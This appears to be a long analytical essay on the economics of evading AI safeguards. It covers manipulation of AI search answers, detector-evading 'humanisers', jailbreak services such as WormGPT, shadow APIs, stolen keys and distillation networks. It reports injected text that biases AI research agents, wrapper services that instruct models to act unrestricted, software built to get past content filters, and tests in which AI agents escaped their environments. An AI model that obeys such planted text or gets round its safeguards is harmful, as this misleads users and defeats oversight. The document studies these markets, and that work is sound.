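### Selling a place in AI answers

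AI search engines retrieve web pages, write an answer from them and cite some of them. Businesses now want their pages cited, and the trade that promises to achieve this is known as generative engine optimisation (GEO).

Researchers usually measure success by how much of an answer draws on a page. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) uses the length of the sentences that cite the page, weighted by where they appear. Using measures of this kind, Aggarwal and colleagues found in *GEO* (2024) that rewriting a page could increase its visibility by up to 40%. Adding quotations, statistics and citations helped, while repeating keywords, an old SEO technique, did not. Answers have limited room, as does the first page of search results. Adding citations more than doubled the visibility of pages that ranked fifth in ordinary search, while the top-ranked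 page lost about 30% of its visibility on average.

An agency that quotes the 40% figure to a customer is leaving out that, on the open web, the engine has to find the page first. These experiments generally give the engine a fixed set of pages that already includes the rewritten one. Suppose the engine retrieves a company's page for one relevant question in twenty, and the page then accounts for 10% of the answer. A 40% improvement raises that share to 14%, but the page's average share across all twenty questions rises from 0.5% to 0.7%.

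*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reviewed 45 studies and reached a similar conclusion. Results varied with the engine, the date, the user's location and the wording of the question, and the same question could produce different answers. The studies seldom showed that an engine would find a page unaided, and almost never showed that rewriting a page had a lasting effect on sales. Customers are therefore buying a product of unproven value, perhaps because they fear that their competitors will buy it.

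The review also notes that helpful editing and manipulation both reach the engine through a page's text. A company can add accurate statistics or text meant to make the model recommend its product regardless of merit. Nestaas and colleagues showed that such manipulation could bias a model's output towards chosen products. They called this a prisoner's dilemma, because each company gains by manipulating the model, but the model's answers get worse for everyone if they all do it.

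Manipulating AI answers may also require less of the scarce reputation that makes links expensive. In research cited by *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), about 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions were to material written by users, such as forum posts, which are usually free to publish. Truelogic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers* describes a Cornell Tech preprint in which 13 planted words put a recommendation into 38–51% of sessions with AI research agents. That is a much stronger effect than most SEO customers could hope for, although success in an experiment is little evidence of how long a forum's moderators would leave such text up.

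In May 2026 Google added attempts to manipulate its AI answers to its definition of spam. It told Search Engine Roundtable it wanted to clarify that the rules covered "all of Google Search". A site that breaks them can lose its place in ordinary results too, so Google can threaten a stronger penalty than a company that runs only a chatbot can. But the penalty doesn't affect someone who plants a recommendation on another person's forum.

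*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) tests a system that sorts sources before the search engine cites them. It keeps the reliable ones, holds doubtful ones in reserve and discards the rest. A strict version will discard some honest pages, a problem that technical defences share with spam filters. The Cornell researchers reportedly found no reliable defence that preserved answer quality. *What Generative Search Engines Like* measures both answer quality and page visibility, which suggests a workable rule for search engines. They have little reason to forbid an edit that makes a page more prominent without making the answer worse.

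### Tools that disguise AI-written text

Schools and publishers use AI-text detectors to identify machine-written work, and this has created another legal market for evasion. A detector typically scores each text and flags those above a threshold. Sellers offer "humanisers", programs that reword AI text to lower the score. In 2024 and 2025, sellers commonly advertised them at about $10 to $30 a month. Customers can test a text on a public detector first, and some sellers include one.

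Early detectors were easy to defeat. OpenAI's detector, released in January 2023, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. In *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built a rewriting model and tested it against several detectors set to flag only 1% of human text. The model cut one detector's success rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. They also proposed that AI companies keep a searchable record of everything their models write. Searching this record caught 80–97% of the rewritten texts in their tests, but the method can't work for a model that people run on their own computers.

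Some newer detectors are much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors, including on text processed by a commercial humaniser. The best still rarely mistook AI text for human text or human text for AI text. Another missed about half or more of the humanised text. A humaniser's success rate therefore depends on the reader's detector, and the buyer may not know which one that is.

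The penalty for being caught also matters. Suppose that an AI-written essay saves a student work worth $200, the humaniser costs $20, and a student who is caught loses the $200 benefit and suffers a penalty equivalent to D dollars. The student gains on average if D is below $160 when the disguise works half the time, or below $3,400 when it works 95% of the time. A school with a weak detector would therefore need severe punishments to deter cheating, and it would impose them on innocent students more often than a school with an accurate detector.

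In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) showed that those mistakes can fall far more heavily on people writing in a second language. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%, so honest writers could reduce their risk of being flagged by using AI.

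These results are three years old, and the best detectors have improved since then. But even a low error rate produces many false accusations when detectors check many papers. Vanderbilt University switched off one detector in August 2023 after calculating that a 1% false positive rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers out of the 75,000 it had submitted the year before. The risk of a false accusation gives students a reason to buy a humaniser even for work they wrote themselves.

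Those customers also make the tools harder to outlaw. In 2022, England made it an offence to sell students finished essays. But a humaniser does much the same thing as software for polishing job applications or business letters, and a seller can advertise it as a writing aid.

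## Jailbreak services: what is sold and whether it works

Jailbreak services sell jailbreaks or chatbots advertised as having no restrictions. They can charge for products that do very little because buyers have trouble checking whether they work. A chatbot sold for cybercrime may talk freely about malicious software, but the buyer learns whether the software works only by using it, and a beginner may not be able to tell why it failed. A student who buys a humaniser, by contrast, can run the essay through a detector before handing it in.

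### Three products

The simplest product is a collection of prompts that customers enter into a mainstream AI model themselves. The second is a wrapper, a chatbot that passes the customer's requests to a mainstream model along with a jailbreak the customer doesn't see. The third is a chatbot that runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter so that it no longer refuses requests.

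| Product | Main cost to the seller | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt collection | Finding jailbreaks | The developer closes the gap, or a customer posts the prompts for free |
| Wrapper around a mainstream model | Finding new jailbreaks and paying for the model | The developer closes the gap, closes the seller's account or retires the model |
| Chatbot on an open-weight model | Computing | The seller loses its hosting, or customers realise they could run the model themselves |

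Prompts are hard to sell for long because any buyer can copy them. A wrapper lets the seller charge every month, but all the customers' requests pass through accounts that the model's developer can examine and close. In February 2025 someone on a criminal forum offered a chatbot that appeared to be a wrapper around xAI's model Grok, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. A seller who runs an open-weight model avoids the developer's oversight, but such models are usually weaker than the best restricted ones.

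Sellers have been moving from individual prompts to finished products. RED Security, a Russian security company, found that forum advertisements for packaged AI services tripled in a year and now make up 34% of posts about attacks and fraud using AI (CNews, *Red Security*, 2026). *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes a seller who was marketing a subscription in September 2026 as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude.

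In CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026), an analyst at the security company BI.ZONE put ordinary subscriptions at $20 to $50 a month and premium ones at $200 to $350, with a few costing $1,000. *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* (Antipov, 2026) reports one at $8. The security company Rapid7 warns that these prices are only a rough guide, because fraud, takedowns and rebranding keep changing them.

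### What the services could do in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this trade. The researchers searched 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 14 commercial services. Its headline figure of 212 also includes 198 free projects that people had set up on two public platforms for AI applications. The researchers identified eight underlying models and collected 182 jailbreak prompts.

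On one platform, the free projects averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular projects unrelated to crime. Anyone charging for a jailbreak in 2023 was competing with a large free supply.

The team obtained nine of the commercial services and sent each one the same requests for malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites three times. The table gives results for the seven services with prices in dollars. The second column shows how often responses to code requests contained code that could compile or run. The last column shows how often responses to email requests were readable and got past a spam filter.

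| Price in 2023 | Usable code | Email that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| $0.78 per 50 messages | 65% | 13% |
| $10, paid once | 57% | 27% |
| $10 per 100 messages | 21% | 13% |
| $64.98 a month | 67% | 25% |
| $90 a month | 5% | 0% |
| $120 a month | 22% | 0% |
| $150, paid once | 52% | 67% |

Lin and colleagues found no clear relationship between price and quality. A service that charged a one-time fee of $10 produced far more usable code than one that charged $90 a month. They classified the $120 service as running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a "censored" model, so its customers were apparently paying for something close to ordinary ChatGPT.

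The team asked the nine services for programs to exploit two known flaws in a call-centre system. Of the programs they supplied, 22 compiled, but none worked against a copy of that system. Seven of the services' programs did work against practice software built to be vulnerable, so the services could produce basic attacks but could not adapt them to a real target.

The services' phishing was also less convincing than what criminals already had. In a test with 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails and 69% of those from before GPT-3.5. For phishing websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. The participants were suspicious, also calling more than a third of the genuine emails phishing, and they could not see senders' addresses or web links. These conditions applied to both kinds of phishing, so the comparison is still informative.

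### What WormGPT earned

WormGPT, which went on sale in 2023 and became the best-known of these services, charged €109 a month. Lin and colleagues traced two of its cryptocurrency addresses, which received $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. These payments probably came from no more than 84 customers, although the service may have had other addresses that the researchers didn't find.

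That is good money for two people over eight weeks, but it is small for an evasion service with worldwide press coverage. By the earlier estimate, the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign would have taken in as much in about four days. The payments also show only what customers spent, not whether they got what they paid for. The researchers paid for WormGPT and received nothing, and several forum users reported the same.

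WormGPT's seller announced its closure and blamed media attention. Others have since used the name. TechRadar's *Malicious LLMs are letting even unskilled hackers to craft dangerous new malware* describes a successor that costs $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access and competes with a free rival. The security company SOCRadar examined two websites trading under the name and found no verifiable link between either one and the original developer. It thinks sites like these are either wrappers around existing models or scams with no product.

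### Buyers who can't judge quality

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was the used car market, where a bad car is called a lemon. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them, so the average quality falls and buyers offer still less.

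The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. Suppose a working service is worth $100 a month to a buyer and a fake one nothing. If buyers think 70% of sellers are honest, they will pay at most $70. A seller who spends $80 a month per customer to provide a good service would lose money at that price, and leaves. As honest sellers leave, buyers become warier and the price falls again, but a seller with no product and no costs can stay in business at almost any price.

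Seventy per cent happens to be the delivery rate Lin and colleagues experienced. They paid for ten services and received seven, while the other three sellers took their money and delivered nothing. At that rate, buyers of $50 subscriptions spend an average of about $71 for each service delivered, whether or not it is any good.

Reviews didn't help buyers much because, although several services had a reputation for cheating customers, the complaints were on other discussion pages, not on the listings where people decided to buy. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still up, although five of the nine services the researchers had obtained no longer worked.

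More recent evidence comes from the leaked source code of one service, which the Russian security company Positive Technologies studied with ITMO University. Открытые системы reported the results in *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* ("Ordinary language models are sold on the darknet as 'hacker AI'", 2026). The service used an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, instructed to act as an unrestricted AI. The model based its answers on publicly available articles about cybersecurity. Two of the advertised features, a network scanner and a generator of viruses that rewrite themselves, did not exist.

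Over 4,000 people had registered with this service, but only about 200 had paid. Access to such chatbots costs $60 to $700, so if each customer paid once, revenue was roughly $12,000 to $140,000. The 95% who never paid may have suspected a fraud or simply wanted something for free.

The BI.ZONE analyst says beginners are the main customers because a finished service saves them from finding jailbreaks or running a model themselves. Beginners are also less able to test the product than skilled programmers, who have less reason to buy it.

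Buyers also risk phishing and data leaks. The security company Kaspersky has reported suspected phishing on the darknet that imitated WormGPT. In February 2026, according to SOCRadar, someone posted what they said was the customer database of a site using the WormGPT name, with email addresses and payment records for more than 19,000 users. If the data are genuine, investigators could use them to find people who wanted such a tool.

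This fraud protects AI developers at no cost to them. In the break-even condition, it lowers q, the share of attempts that succeed, and raises L, the buyer's expected loss. It may also discourage sellers from improving their products, because a seller who spends money on a better chatbot will struggle to convince buyers that it is better than a fake.

This protection is weaker against skilled criminals. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), by Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio of Microsoft, applied Akerlof's argument to stolen bank details. They argued that cheats impose a tax on every deal in an open market, so criminals with something valuable avoid that market and work with partners they trust. This leaves the open market to inexperienced people and those who cheat them. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, the best ones will seldom appear on a public forum.

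### What forum users said

Hughes and colleagues, cited earlier for evidence that refusals slow abuse, studied how people on cybercrime forums used AI. They selected 97,895 threads about AI that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,202 of these by hand, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

They chose some threads at random, some at random within topics, and some with an AI model that searched for people discussing AI-assisted coding. The model's selection alone would have been misleading, because it picked out long discussions among a fairly small group and missed uses that were much more common.

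The researchers use "Dark AI" to mean chatbots advertised to criminals as having no restrictions. Sellers announced new ones on most of the major forums until late 2024. But discussion of them had been falling since early 2024, and people talked instead about jailbreaking mainstream models. Interest was modest even at its height, and WormGPT always had fewer than 25 threads at any one time.

Most people who posted about Dark AI were asking for free access or speculating about the future of hacking. Some were excited that a chatbot would discuss illegal subjects at all, although the conversations they posted were very general. The team found no significant evidence that beginners had learned from these tools or used them to build something that worked. People who said they had developed one widely reported chatbot admitted in 2024 that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and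 that a known jailbreak would give equal or better results.

Hughes and colleagues cite a separate study of 160 forum threads, which similarly found that people were mostly trying to jailbreak or adopt mainstream tools and had little success with custom-made ones.

### How long a jailbreak lasts

Early jailbreaks of mainstream models often succeeded. After late 2024, forum users complained that working ones were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. In the first half of 2026 they were still looking for jailbreaks, and the ones they shared had become more elaborate. These are only users' impressions, but the complaints are credible because people who trade in jailbreaks have no obvious reason to exaggerate how quickly they fail.

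Jailbreaks that soon stop working raise a seller's costs, because the seller has to keep replacing them. If, for illustration, finding a jailbreak takes $500 worth of someone's time and each one lasts a week, keeping a wrapper working costs about $2,000 a month, not counting the model. A seller charging $50 a month needs 40 customers to cover that. At $8 a month the seller needs 250, which is more than the 200 or so people who ever paid for the service whose code leaked. A seller might therefore prefer an open-weight model. The developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak for those copies keeps working.

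Selling a jailbreak probably shortens the time it works, because the AI model's developer can buy a subscription like anyone else. Hiding the prompt gives little protection. Lin and colleagues recovered the prompts of 54 of the 55 free projects that concealed them. Someone who finds a jailbreak and tells nobody may be able to use it for much longer, so the forum complaints are evidence only about jailbreaks in public circulation.

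Developers can also end a service without meaning to. Of the five services that Lin's team found were no longer working in March 2024, three had stopped because OpenAI retired the models they ran on. The other two no longer had websites. Reporting the free projects to their hosting platforms for abuse had much less effect, and about three-quarters of them were still available months later.

### Whether refusals deserve the credit

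Hughes and colleagues see compelling evidence that model safeguards hinder beginners and make AI harder to use for large-scale crime, even though people can get past them. They compare safeguards to repeated police action against illegal services, which seldom eliminates a trade but makes it more expensive to take part in. They also write that safeguards "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers".

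The best evidence that safeguards work is the frustration of people who want jailbreaks and can't keep one working. Image generation provides a second example. In 2023 a forum seller was charging $1 per picture to make fake nudes of real women, which suggests that many customers couldn't easily make them themselves. When Grok's image generator let ordinary users make sexualised pictures of real people in early 2026, the abuse became so widespread that some people called for a ban on the whole platform.

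The decline in talk about Dark AI is weaker evidence, because other explanations fit it equally well. Most cybercriminals use ready-made scripts and need little new code, so few of them need a chatbot that writes malicious software. When they do want programming help, it is often for a task that is harmless in itself, such as sorting emails or building a website, and a mainstream model will help with that without a jailbreak. Customers may also have lost interest because the Dark AI chatbots were bad.

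A jailbreak that stops working every week repeatedly disrupts large-scale abuse, but someone who wants to misuse a model once may need the jailbreak to work for only an afternoon. The study's evidence comes mostly from people trying to make money, so it provides little information about one-off misuse.

Stricter refusals also block more legitimate requests, because a network administrator trying to stop an attack may ask how it works in the same words as an attacker.

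### Why advertisements increased

Security companies say the market is growing. RED Security examined over 700,000 advertisements from October 2025 to October 2026 and found that demand for AI tools for attacks and fraud had grown about fivefold in a year (Третьяк, *Дипфейки и джейлбрейк*, 2026). Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon describes a similar surge (Muncaster, *Infosecurity Europe*, 2026).

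RED Security counted advertisements, which measure supply better than demand. Posting one costs almost nothing, and a seller with no product can post as many as an honest one. In a market for lemons, advertisements can therefore multiply without any increase in satisfied customers. The count also covers much more than jailbreak services, including deepfakes. It is also hard to reconcile with the company's other finding. If all advertisements grew fivefold while packaged services only tripled, the share of packaged services would have fallen, yet the company says the market shifted towards them. The two figures probably cover different kinds of post.

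Companies that sell protection against cybercrime also benefit when the threat looks large. This is a reason to prefer evidence such as payments and leaked customer records over the companies' own figures, though those figures may still be accurate.

The forum study contains some support for the companies. Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, which raised the number of threads from 97,895 to 175,290. That is roughly 11,000 new threads a month in 2026, up from about 2,600 a month before that, although part of the increase could come from changes in what the researchers collected. They read 575 threads from the extended sample and saw more requests for AI-related services, such as removing the watermarks that mainstream models add to images, and more people advertising skill with AI. They also saw notably more scams, many involving fake offers of access to Claude.

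So criminals' interest in AI can grow quickly while the market for chatbots made for crime stays small. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) summarises research consistent with this, which found that criminals mainly share prompts, tools and access and seldom develop their own AI. Much of that access comes from resold and stolen accounts, which are sold in a separate market.

### Skilled users and stronger models

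Open forums are a poor place to look for the most capable criminals. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see invitation-only groups or private communications, and that some communities may have moved to services like Telegram and Discord. But they argue that if AI had transformed hacking, someone would already be selling the resulting tools or guides on the forums, as happened with earlier techniques.

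This argument is stronger for techniques that are worth more when sold than when kept. A method that keeps working when many people use it will probably reach the market. But a jailbreak stops working sooner when more people know about it, so its owner has a reason to keep it secret, as Herley and Florêncio would expect. The absence of good jailbreaks on the forums is therefore fairly strong evidence that beginners don't have them, but weak evidence that professionals don't.

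AI developers can examine how people use their models, so they can see some activity that forum studies miss. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that an espionage group had used its coding assistant, mostly to automate widely available hacking tools and run them on a larger scale. Hughes and colleagues cite an article that disputes how well this worked, and note that most such reports involve groups linked to governments. Developers' reports can describe skilled users in detail, but they cover only those the developer caught using its own models.

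The study by Positive Technologies and ITMO University collected 55 documented cases of AI use in cyberattacks. In five of them, the AI acted with little or no human direction. Those five include lawful searches for software flaws and tests in which AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into real systems, so not all of them were crimes. There are too few cases to show how common such attacks are, and most successful attackers don't publish what they did.

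The models have improved a great deal since Lin's team tested the services in 2023, when none of the 22 programs that compiled could exploit the system they were written for. In the rankings that Открытые системы describes, the best AI systems now complete 93–100% of the tasks in one widely used test of hacking skill and 91–97% in another. The 2023 results therefore don't show what a jailbreak of a leading model could produce today.

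The services have not necessarily kept up with newer models. CNews identifies the model inside the leaked service as Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, so its customers get little benefit from three years of progress. But stronger models increase v, the value of one successful use, for anyone who gets a working jailbreak. A buyer who could profit by thousands of dollars from one good answer can tolerate several fraudulent sellers and a jailbreak that fails within a week.

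Up to July 2026, Hughes and colleagues still found no sign that AI had transformed the technical side of cybercrime. Forum members had begun using Claude widely for programming, as legitimate companies had, but only those who could already program benefited much. Many of the others announced that they had finished a project with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

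## Resold and stolen access to AI models

The forum members who use Claude for programming need an account more than a jailbreak. People who can't open an account, or don't want to pay full price, can buy access from someone else. Other customers include students, scientists and, according to the US government, some of China's best-known AI companies. Much of what they ask for is work the model would do for any paying customer.

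### Why developers restrict access

Some restrictions depend on where the customer is. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and cites national security as the reason in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). According to *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's API, the interface other programs use to send requests to its models, can't be reached directly from China, Russia or Iran. A seller with an account in a permitted country can pass on requests from people in restricted ones.

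Payment for access covers the cost of computing and ties an account to a card. Developers set API prices with companies in mind, and Zhang and colleagues note that these prices can be too high for a student or an individual researcher. Other people can afford the price but have no card the developer accepts, while unofficial sellers often take Alipay or WeChat payments.

Developers also judge customers by their account history. A joint advisory by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. Such checks make an older account with an ordinary history worth more to an abuser than a new one.

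Identity checks restrict access to people the developer can identify and ban. The migrant workers who pass Claude's check on behalf of customers in Russia are selling their eligibility.

These restrictions create two kinds of buyer. People who could open their own account will buy from a reseller only if it charges less than the developer. People in blocked countries can't buy at the official price, so a reseller may be able to charge them more.

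### Four supplies

| Supply | What the seller pays for | What usually ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared or resold subscription | The monthly fee | The developer notices too much use for one person |
| Accounts opened in bulk | Phone codes, often from SIM farms, and whatever else registration requires | The developer links the accounts and closes them |
| Stolen key | Finding the key or buying it from a thief | The owner notices the bill and cancels the key |
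| Shadow API | Access from any of the other supplies, or a cheaper model to use instead | The seller closes or loses its own access |

A shadow API is an unofficial paid service that claims to pass requests on to a restricted AI model. The other three are possible sources of the access it sells.

Subscriptions are worth sharing because they charge a flat fee for use that varies widely. Suppose a subscription costs $200 a month and allows use that would cost $1,000 through the API, but a typical subscriber uses only $100 worth. A reseller who splits one subscription among five people at $60 each makes $100 a month, and each buyer pays $140 less than the full price. The developer may have to supply $1,000 worth of use, at API prices, for $200.

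Companies can also get cheaper access without a reseller. The three agencies say that Chinese AI companies cut their costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers. The agencies advise American companies to compare each customer's usage with the number of subscriptions it pays for. That should reveal a large team sharing a few accounts, but one person who works long hours with several AI agents could have a similar level of usage.

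### Shadow APIs and the researchers who use them

Shadow APIs also have customers outside criminal forums, including AI researchers. Among papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024, Zhang and colleagues found 92 whose published code used an AI model through an API. Of these, 21 (23%) used at least one shadow API. The team then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that connected to the same services, and repeated the search with each new service it found.

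One study found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places, such as China, where AI developers restrict access. The method finds only services used by people who publish their code, so the count is a poor guide to the size of the whole market.

Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Eleven services used freely available software for pooling and redistributing access to AI models, so starting one takes little investment. Four had closed by the time of writing, cutting off customers whose projects depended on them.

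The team tested eight models on each of three popular services, for 24 combinations in all. Its main test sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations (45.83%) failed because their answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right model but differed from it by an unusual amount. On services the team had set up itself, the test wrongly failed 3% of the honest ones and missed 5% of the substitutes. At that rate, 24 honest combinations would produce about one false alarm, so errors in the test can't easily explain eleven failures.

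The test is less reliable at identifying which model was substituted. At two services, the answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But both services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 in a mathematics competition, and a model that small should have done far worse. Customers may well have received something other than GPT-5, but probably not GLM-4-9B.

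A service can also supply the right model and still give bad answers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.82% of the time through the official API and about 37% of the time through all three shadow APIs, though its answers always passed the identity test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sellers had limited how much the model reasoned before answering, which would save them money. The three services' results were almost identical, so they may have shared a supplier or a setting. The drop on the medical questions was the worst case by a wide margin. On science and mathematics questions, the most faithful of the three services averaged only 2.64 percentage points below the official API.

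Price did not predict how far accuracy fell across the 24 combinations, although a weak relationship could go undetected in so small a sample. One service charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini and returned answers that resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is free to download. Zhang and colleagues compare the trade to a market for lemons, a comparison also made for jailbreak services.

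A buyer's own test may not expose the fraud either. On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43% and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 45%. The gap was wider in competition mathematics, where they scored 3% and 14%. Some sellers now use badges to claim that their models have passed verification, and independent sites offer to test them. But a seller can supply the real model during a test and a cheaper one afterwards.

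Substitution can also distort research on AI safety. Zhang and colleagues tried several known jailbreaks and had another model score how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 1. With one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. A researcher who tested Gemini through a shadow API would have concluded that it was safer than it was.

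The team estimates that repeating a paper's experiments would cost $50 to $500 in API fees and about $2,000 of a researcher's time. If the official fees are $500 and a shadow API charges half, the researcher saves $250 but risks spending $2,500 to redo the work. The saving is worthwhile only if the chance of having to redo it is below 10%. Without a shadow API, though, a researcher in a blocked country may have to use a different model or not do the study.

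### Stolen keys and the case against Storm-2139

An API key is a string of characters that identifies the customer sending a request, so the developer knows whom to bill. Anyone who has the key can use the model at that customer's expense.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over stolen keys to its Azure OpenAI Service, which provides OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft identified four of them two months later. Its proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group took keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used them to make thousands of harmful images, many of them fake intimate pictures of celebrities. Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024 but did not know how the group had obtained all the keys. Programmers sometimes leave keys in published code, and thieves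 search for them.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and describes a division of labour much like that in older evasion markets. Creators wrote the software, providers adapted it and supplied it to customers, often at several levels of service and price, and users made the images. According to the complaint, customers could use the software through a simple interface without writing code. It was also designed to interfere with Microsoft's content filtering, so customers bought access and help getting past refusals together. Three of the seven alleged users showed no sign of having made forbidden images and may have wanted only the access.

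A seller of stolen access pays nothing for the computing, so the income from a key depends mainly on how long the key works. Suppose customers use $1,000 worth of a model each day through one key, and the seller charges them half price. The seller makes $500 if the owner cancels the key after a day, but about $15,000 if the owner notices only when the monthly bill arrives. A spending alert costs the owner almost nothing and could remove most of the seller's income.

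The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that was central to the operation. When the case became public in January 2025, people in the group's chat channels began guessing who the unnamed defendants were, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One sender claimed that a single service had over 3,500 users, but the sender may have been a rival or a member trying to shift the blame, so the number is weak evidence of the group's size. The accusations suggest that the lawsuit frightened people, which raises L, the expected loss from being caught.

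It is less clear how much the seizure reduced the trade. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* states that it cut off the group's revenue, but gives no figures from before and after. The same page reports that seizing the infrastructure of Storm-1152, which sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts, reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%, though Microsoft doesn't say how long the reduction lasted. A similar result would be harder to achieve for stolen keys, because sellers take them from customers whose security Microsoft doesn't control.

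Other sellers were active a year later. Between December 2025 and January 2026, researchers at Pillar Security ran decoy systems that looked like poorly protected AI servers. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, report 35,000 attack sessions on these decoys, an average of 972 a day. They describe a three-step supply chain. Automated scanners look for AI systems that organisations have left open to the internet, a second set of computers checks which of these systems work, and a marketplace sells the access. The checks typically began two to eight hours after a scan.

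The marketplace advertised access to more than 30 AI providers at 40–60% below list price. Each dollar a customer pays therefore buys $1.67 to $2.50 worth of use at list price, and somebody else may be billed for it. This resale is far less wasteful than spam, but the cost can fall on a single business because of one forgotten password.

Pillar sells protection against such attacks, and it counted attempts on decoys, not sales. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign that seemed to be looking for ways into companies' internal systems. Many of the scanners' targets were unprotected servers, some of them running models that anyone can download. A buyer of access to those servers would get the use of someone else's computing power, but not necessarily a restricted model.

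The discount is surprisingly small, given how little the access costs sellers to supply. Competition among CAPTCHA farms pushed prices down close to workers' wages, and competition should eventually push the price of stolen access well below half price too. The discount may be small because sellers have few competitors, or because they spend more than it appears on replacing access that stops working. The marketplace accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency, so at least some of its income depended on a company that could close its account.

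### Account networks that copy a model's abilities

The largest known buyers of unofficial access want a model's answers for distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

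The companies bought their access from resellers, according to Anthropic. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and made distillation requests harder to spot by mixing them with unrelated customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Similarly, the market for fake Twitter accounts recovered quickly because merchants still had everything they needed to make more.

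Bans alone would probably not stop such a buyer, because replacing accounts costs so little. Sixteen million exchanges from 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each. If each account cost, say, $5 to open, all of them would cost $120,000, or about three-quarters of a cent per exchange. Closing accounts twice as fast would raise that to a cent and a half. The increase would matter little to an AI company that expects to save months of research, although a spammer who earns a thousandth of a cent per message would lose money at either price.

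The volume grew after Anthropic's announcement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) summarises a September report in which Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies. Anthropic linked more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than 23 million to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in just 14 days of July to DeepSeek. Some of the increase could reflect better detection. But Anthropic had already tightened its checks on the account types fraudsters used most, and judging by the new figures, those checks do not seem to have kept determined buyers out.

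On 8 September the three US agencies published their advisory, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies describe a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations" and say that buyers' software automatically switches to another route when a developer blocks one. They go further than Anthropic by calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and they believe the Chinese government probably knew about it.

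China rejects the accusations. Its Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reports. When the White House made similar claims in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* quotes the embassy saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". None of the three companies Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

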